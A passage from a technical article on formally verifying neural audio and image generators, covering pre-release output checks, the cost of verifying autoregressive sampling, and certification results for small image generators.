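which lies between −c and c whatever the network computes. The guarantee covers samples, not the sound from the loudspeaker, which can peak between two samples. For a tone at a quarter of the sampling rate, all the samples can fall at 71% of the true peak, so the sound can exceed the limit by 3 dB. An engineer can allow for this by setting c lower.

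The same approach works for any condition that a program can check on a finished output. The provider runs the check before release and discards or regenerates whatever fails, so every released output meets the condition.

| Requirement | Condition to check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No excessive peaks | Every sample lies between −c and c | Peaks between samples |
| The output carries a mark | The detector finds it | Later changes may erase it |
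| The speech matches the text | The transcript equals the text | The recogniser may be wrong |
| The music is not a copy | Similarity to every listed recording is below a threshold | The measure may miss a copy, or the list may be incomplete |
| The voice is not a living singer's | Distance from every listed voice is above a threshold | The measure may disagree with listeners |

The last two conditions depend on a measure of similarity. The measure can be an exact rule, such as that no ten seconds of output match a training recording token for token. A program can check this reliably, but a new performance of the same melody would pass. Measures that detect shared melodies are usually networks, and their mistakes can carry over into any proof that uses them. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) examines similarity measures for this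 purpose. None of these measures can determine whether a resemblance is unlawful.

A provider could use speaker recognition vectors to require that generated voices keep a minimum distance from the voice of each singer on a list. This would also block the voices of other singers who happen to sound similar.

Even if generated audio is checked before release, a verifier still has two tasks. One is to cover what happens to the sound afterwards, such as whether a watermark can still be detected after the sound is altered. The other is to bound how often the generator fails, because a live telephone system cannot discard a sentence after the caller has heard half of it.

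### Sampling, long outputs and repeated passes

A proof about a generator has to cover a range of prompts or random numbers, because running the model once shows what it does with a single prompt and a single set of random numbers. Prompts change by whole words, so a tester can go through a list of them, but the random numbers are harder to cover.

Suppose a music model produces 50 frames a second with 4 tokens in each. Thirty seconds of music then contain

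30 × 50 × 4 = 6,000 tokens,

and the model draws each one at random. If it chooses the four tokens of a frame together, it runs its network 1,500 times, and each run depends on the tokens before it. PROVER unrolled its spoken-digit classifier into an average of 14.7 copies, about a hundredth as many, and its networks were far smaller.

Drawing a token also makes the output jump. With the random number fixed at 0.499, a model chooses token A if A has a probability of 0.500, but token B if A's probability falls to 0.498. The two outputs can then become different pieces of music. A verifier with even slightly loose bounds cannot determine which token the model will choose, so it has to follow both. If this happens at 1% of the 6,000 draws, there are 2⁶⁰ sequences to follow, or about a billion billion.

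Some audio generators need fewer passes through the network than others. *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023) divides neural vocoders, which turn a mel spectrogram into a waveform, into autoregressive models such as WaveNet, diffusion models and GAN-based models. A GAN-based vocoder is trained against a second network that judges its output, and it needs only a single pass, according to *MelShield* (2026).

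| Generator | Passes for 30 seconds of sound |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, one sample at a time at 16 kHz | 480,000 |
| Token-based, 50 frames a second | 1,500 |
| Diffusion with 50 stages (an invented number) | 50 |
| GAN-based vocoder | 1 |

A GAN-based vocoder is the most promising component to verify. But it is only the last step of a speech generator, so a proof about it would not show that its input spectrogram contained the right words.

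### Proofs about image generators

There appears to be no published proof of any property of an audio generator. The nearest results concern small generators of images.

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), Mirman, Gehr and Vechev verified a decoder that turns 32 or 64 numbers into a 64 × 64 picture of a face. They took the encodings of two pictures and considered every point on the straight line between them. Moving along the line may turn the head or add a moustache. A second network detects 40 attributes, such as baldness, and they asked over how much of the line a given attribute stays the same.

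Star sets and linear relaxations cannot answer this well because they are convex, while the faces along the line form a curved path. A convex set that contains two pictures also contains their average, which looks like a double exposure. Similarly, a star set that contains two songs also contains both playing at once at half volume. ApproxLine, apparently an early version of GenProve, follows the curved path itself.

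1. It starts with the line, which holds 100% of the points.
2. At each ReLU, it splits every segment that crosses zero, so that each piece stays straight, and records the share of points in each piece.
3. When there are too many pieces, it encloses neighbouring short ones in a box and adds up their shares.
4. At the end, it adds up the shares of all the pieces that certainly satisfy the property, which gives a lower bound. Adding those that might satisfy it gives an upper bound.

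In a small example, a path of four segments becomes six after a ReLU. The program replaces five of them with a box that contains 60% of the points. The whole box satisfies the property, but part of the remaining segment violates it, so at least 60% of the points satisfy the property.

On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, the two bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the program took under 30 seconds. The decoder had about 74,000 neurons and the attribute detector 25,000. When the researchers added a moustache to one face, 30 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line. "No beard" held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Unlike an estimate from sampling, these bounds can be wrong only because of rounding. But they cover only one line through the possible encodings, and they describe the attribute detector's output, which may differ from what a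 person sees.

The verification contest includes larger generators. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, three tools solved all 21 problems about generators that draw a picture for a requested distance, proving the property in 9 and finding a counterexample in 12. These networks have up to 68 million weights, but they can still be verified because each has only five inputs, the distance and four random numbers, and each input varies over a small range. A verifier can divide each of the five ranges into ten parts and check the resulting 100,000 boxes, whereas dividing 6,000 ranges in the same way would give 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

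Another set of problems uses a generator to describe realistic changes. The generator slants handwritten digits, and the property to be verified is that a classifier still labels them correctly. Three tools solved all 72 problems, with 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples. A generator of room echoes could be used in the same way to verify a siren classifier.

The size of the output would not prevent a first proof about sound. A 64 × 64 colour picture contains 12,288 numbers, as many as 0.77 seconds of audio at 16 kHz. A researcher could start with a single-pass generator of short warning tones that has a few controls, such as pitch and sharpness. The property would not need a second network to judge the result. For a tone requested at 1,000 Hz, it could be

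E(950 to 1,050 Hz) − 0.9 × E(all frequencies) ≥ 0,

where E is the energy in a band. This requires at least 90% of the energy to be close to the requested pitch. Energy comes from a Fourier transform and a squaring, which PROVER already handles. A provider could also check each tone after generating it, so the proof would be most useful in an alarm that has to sound at once and has no time for a second attempt.
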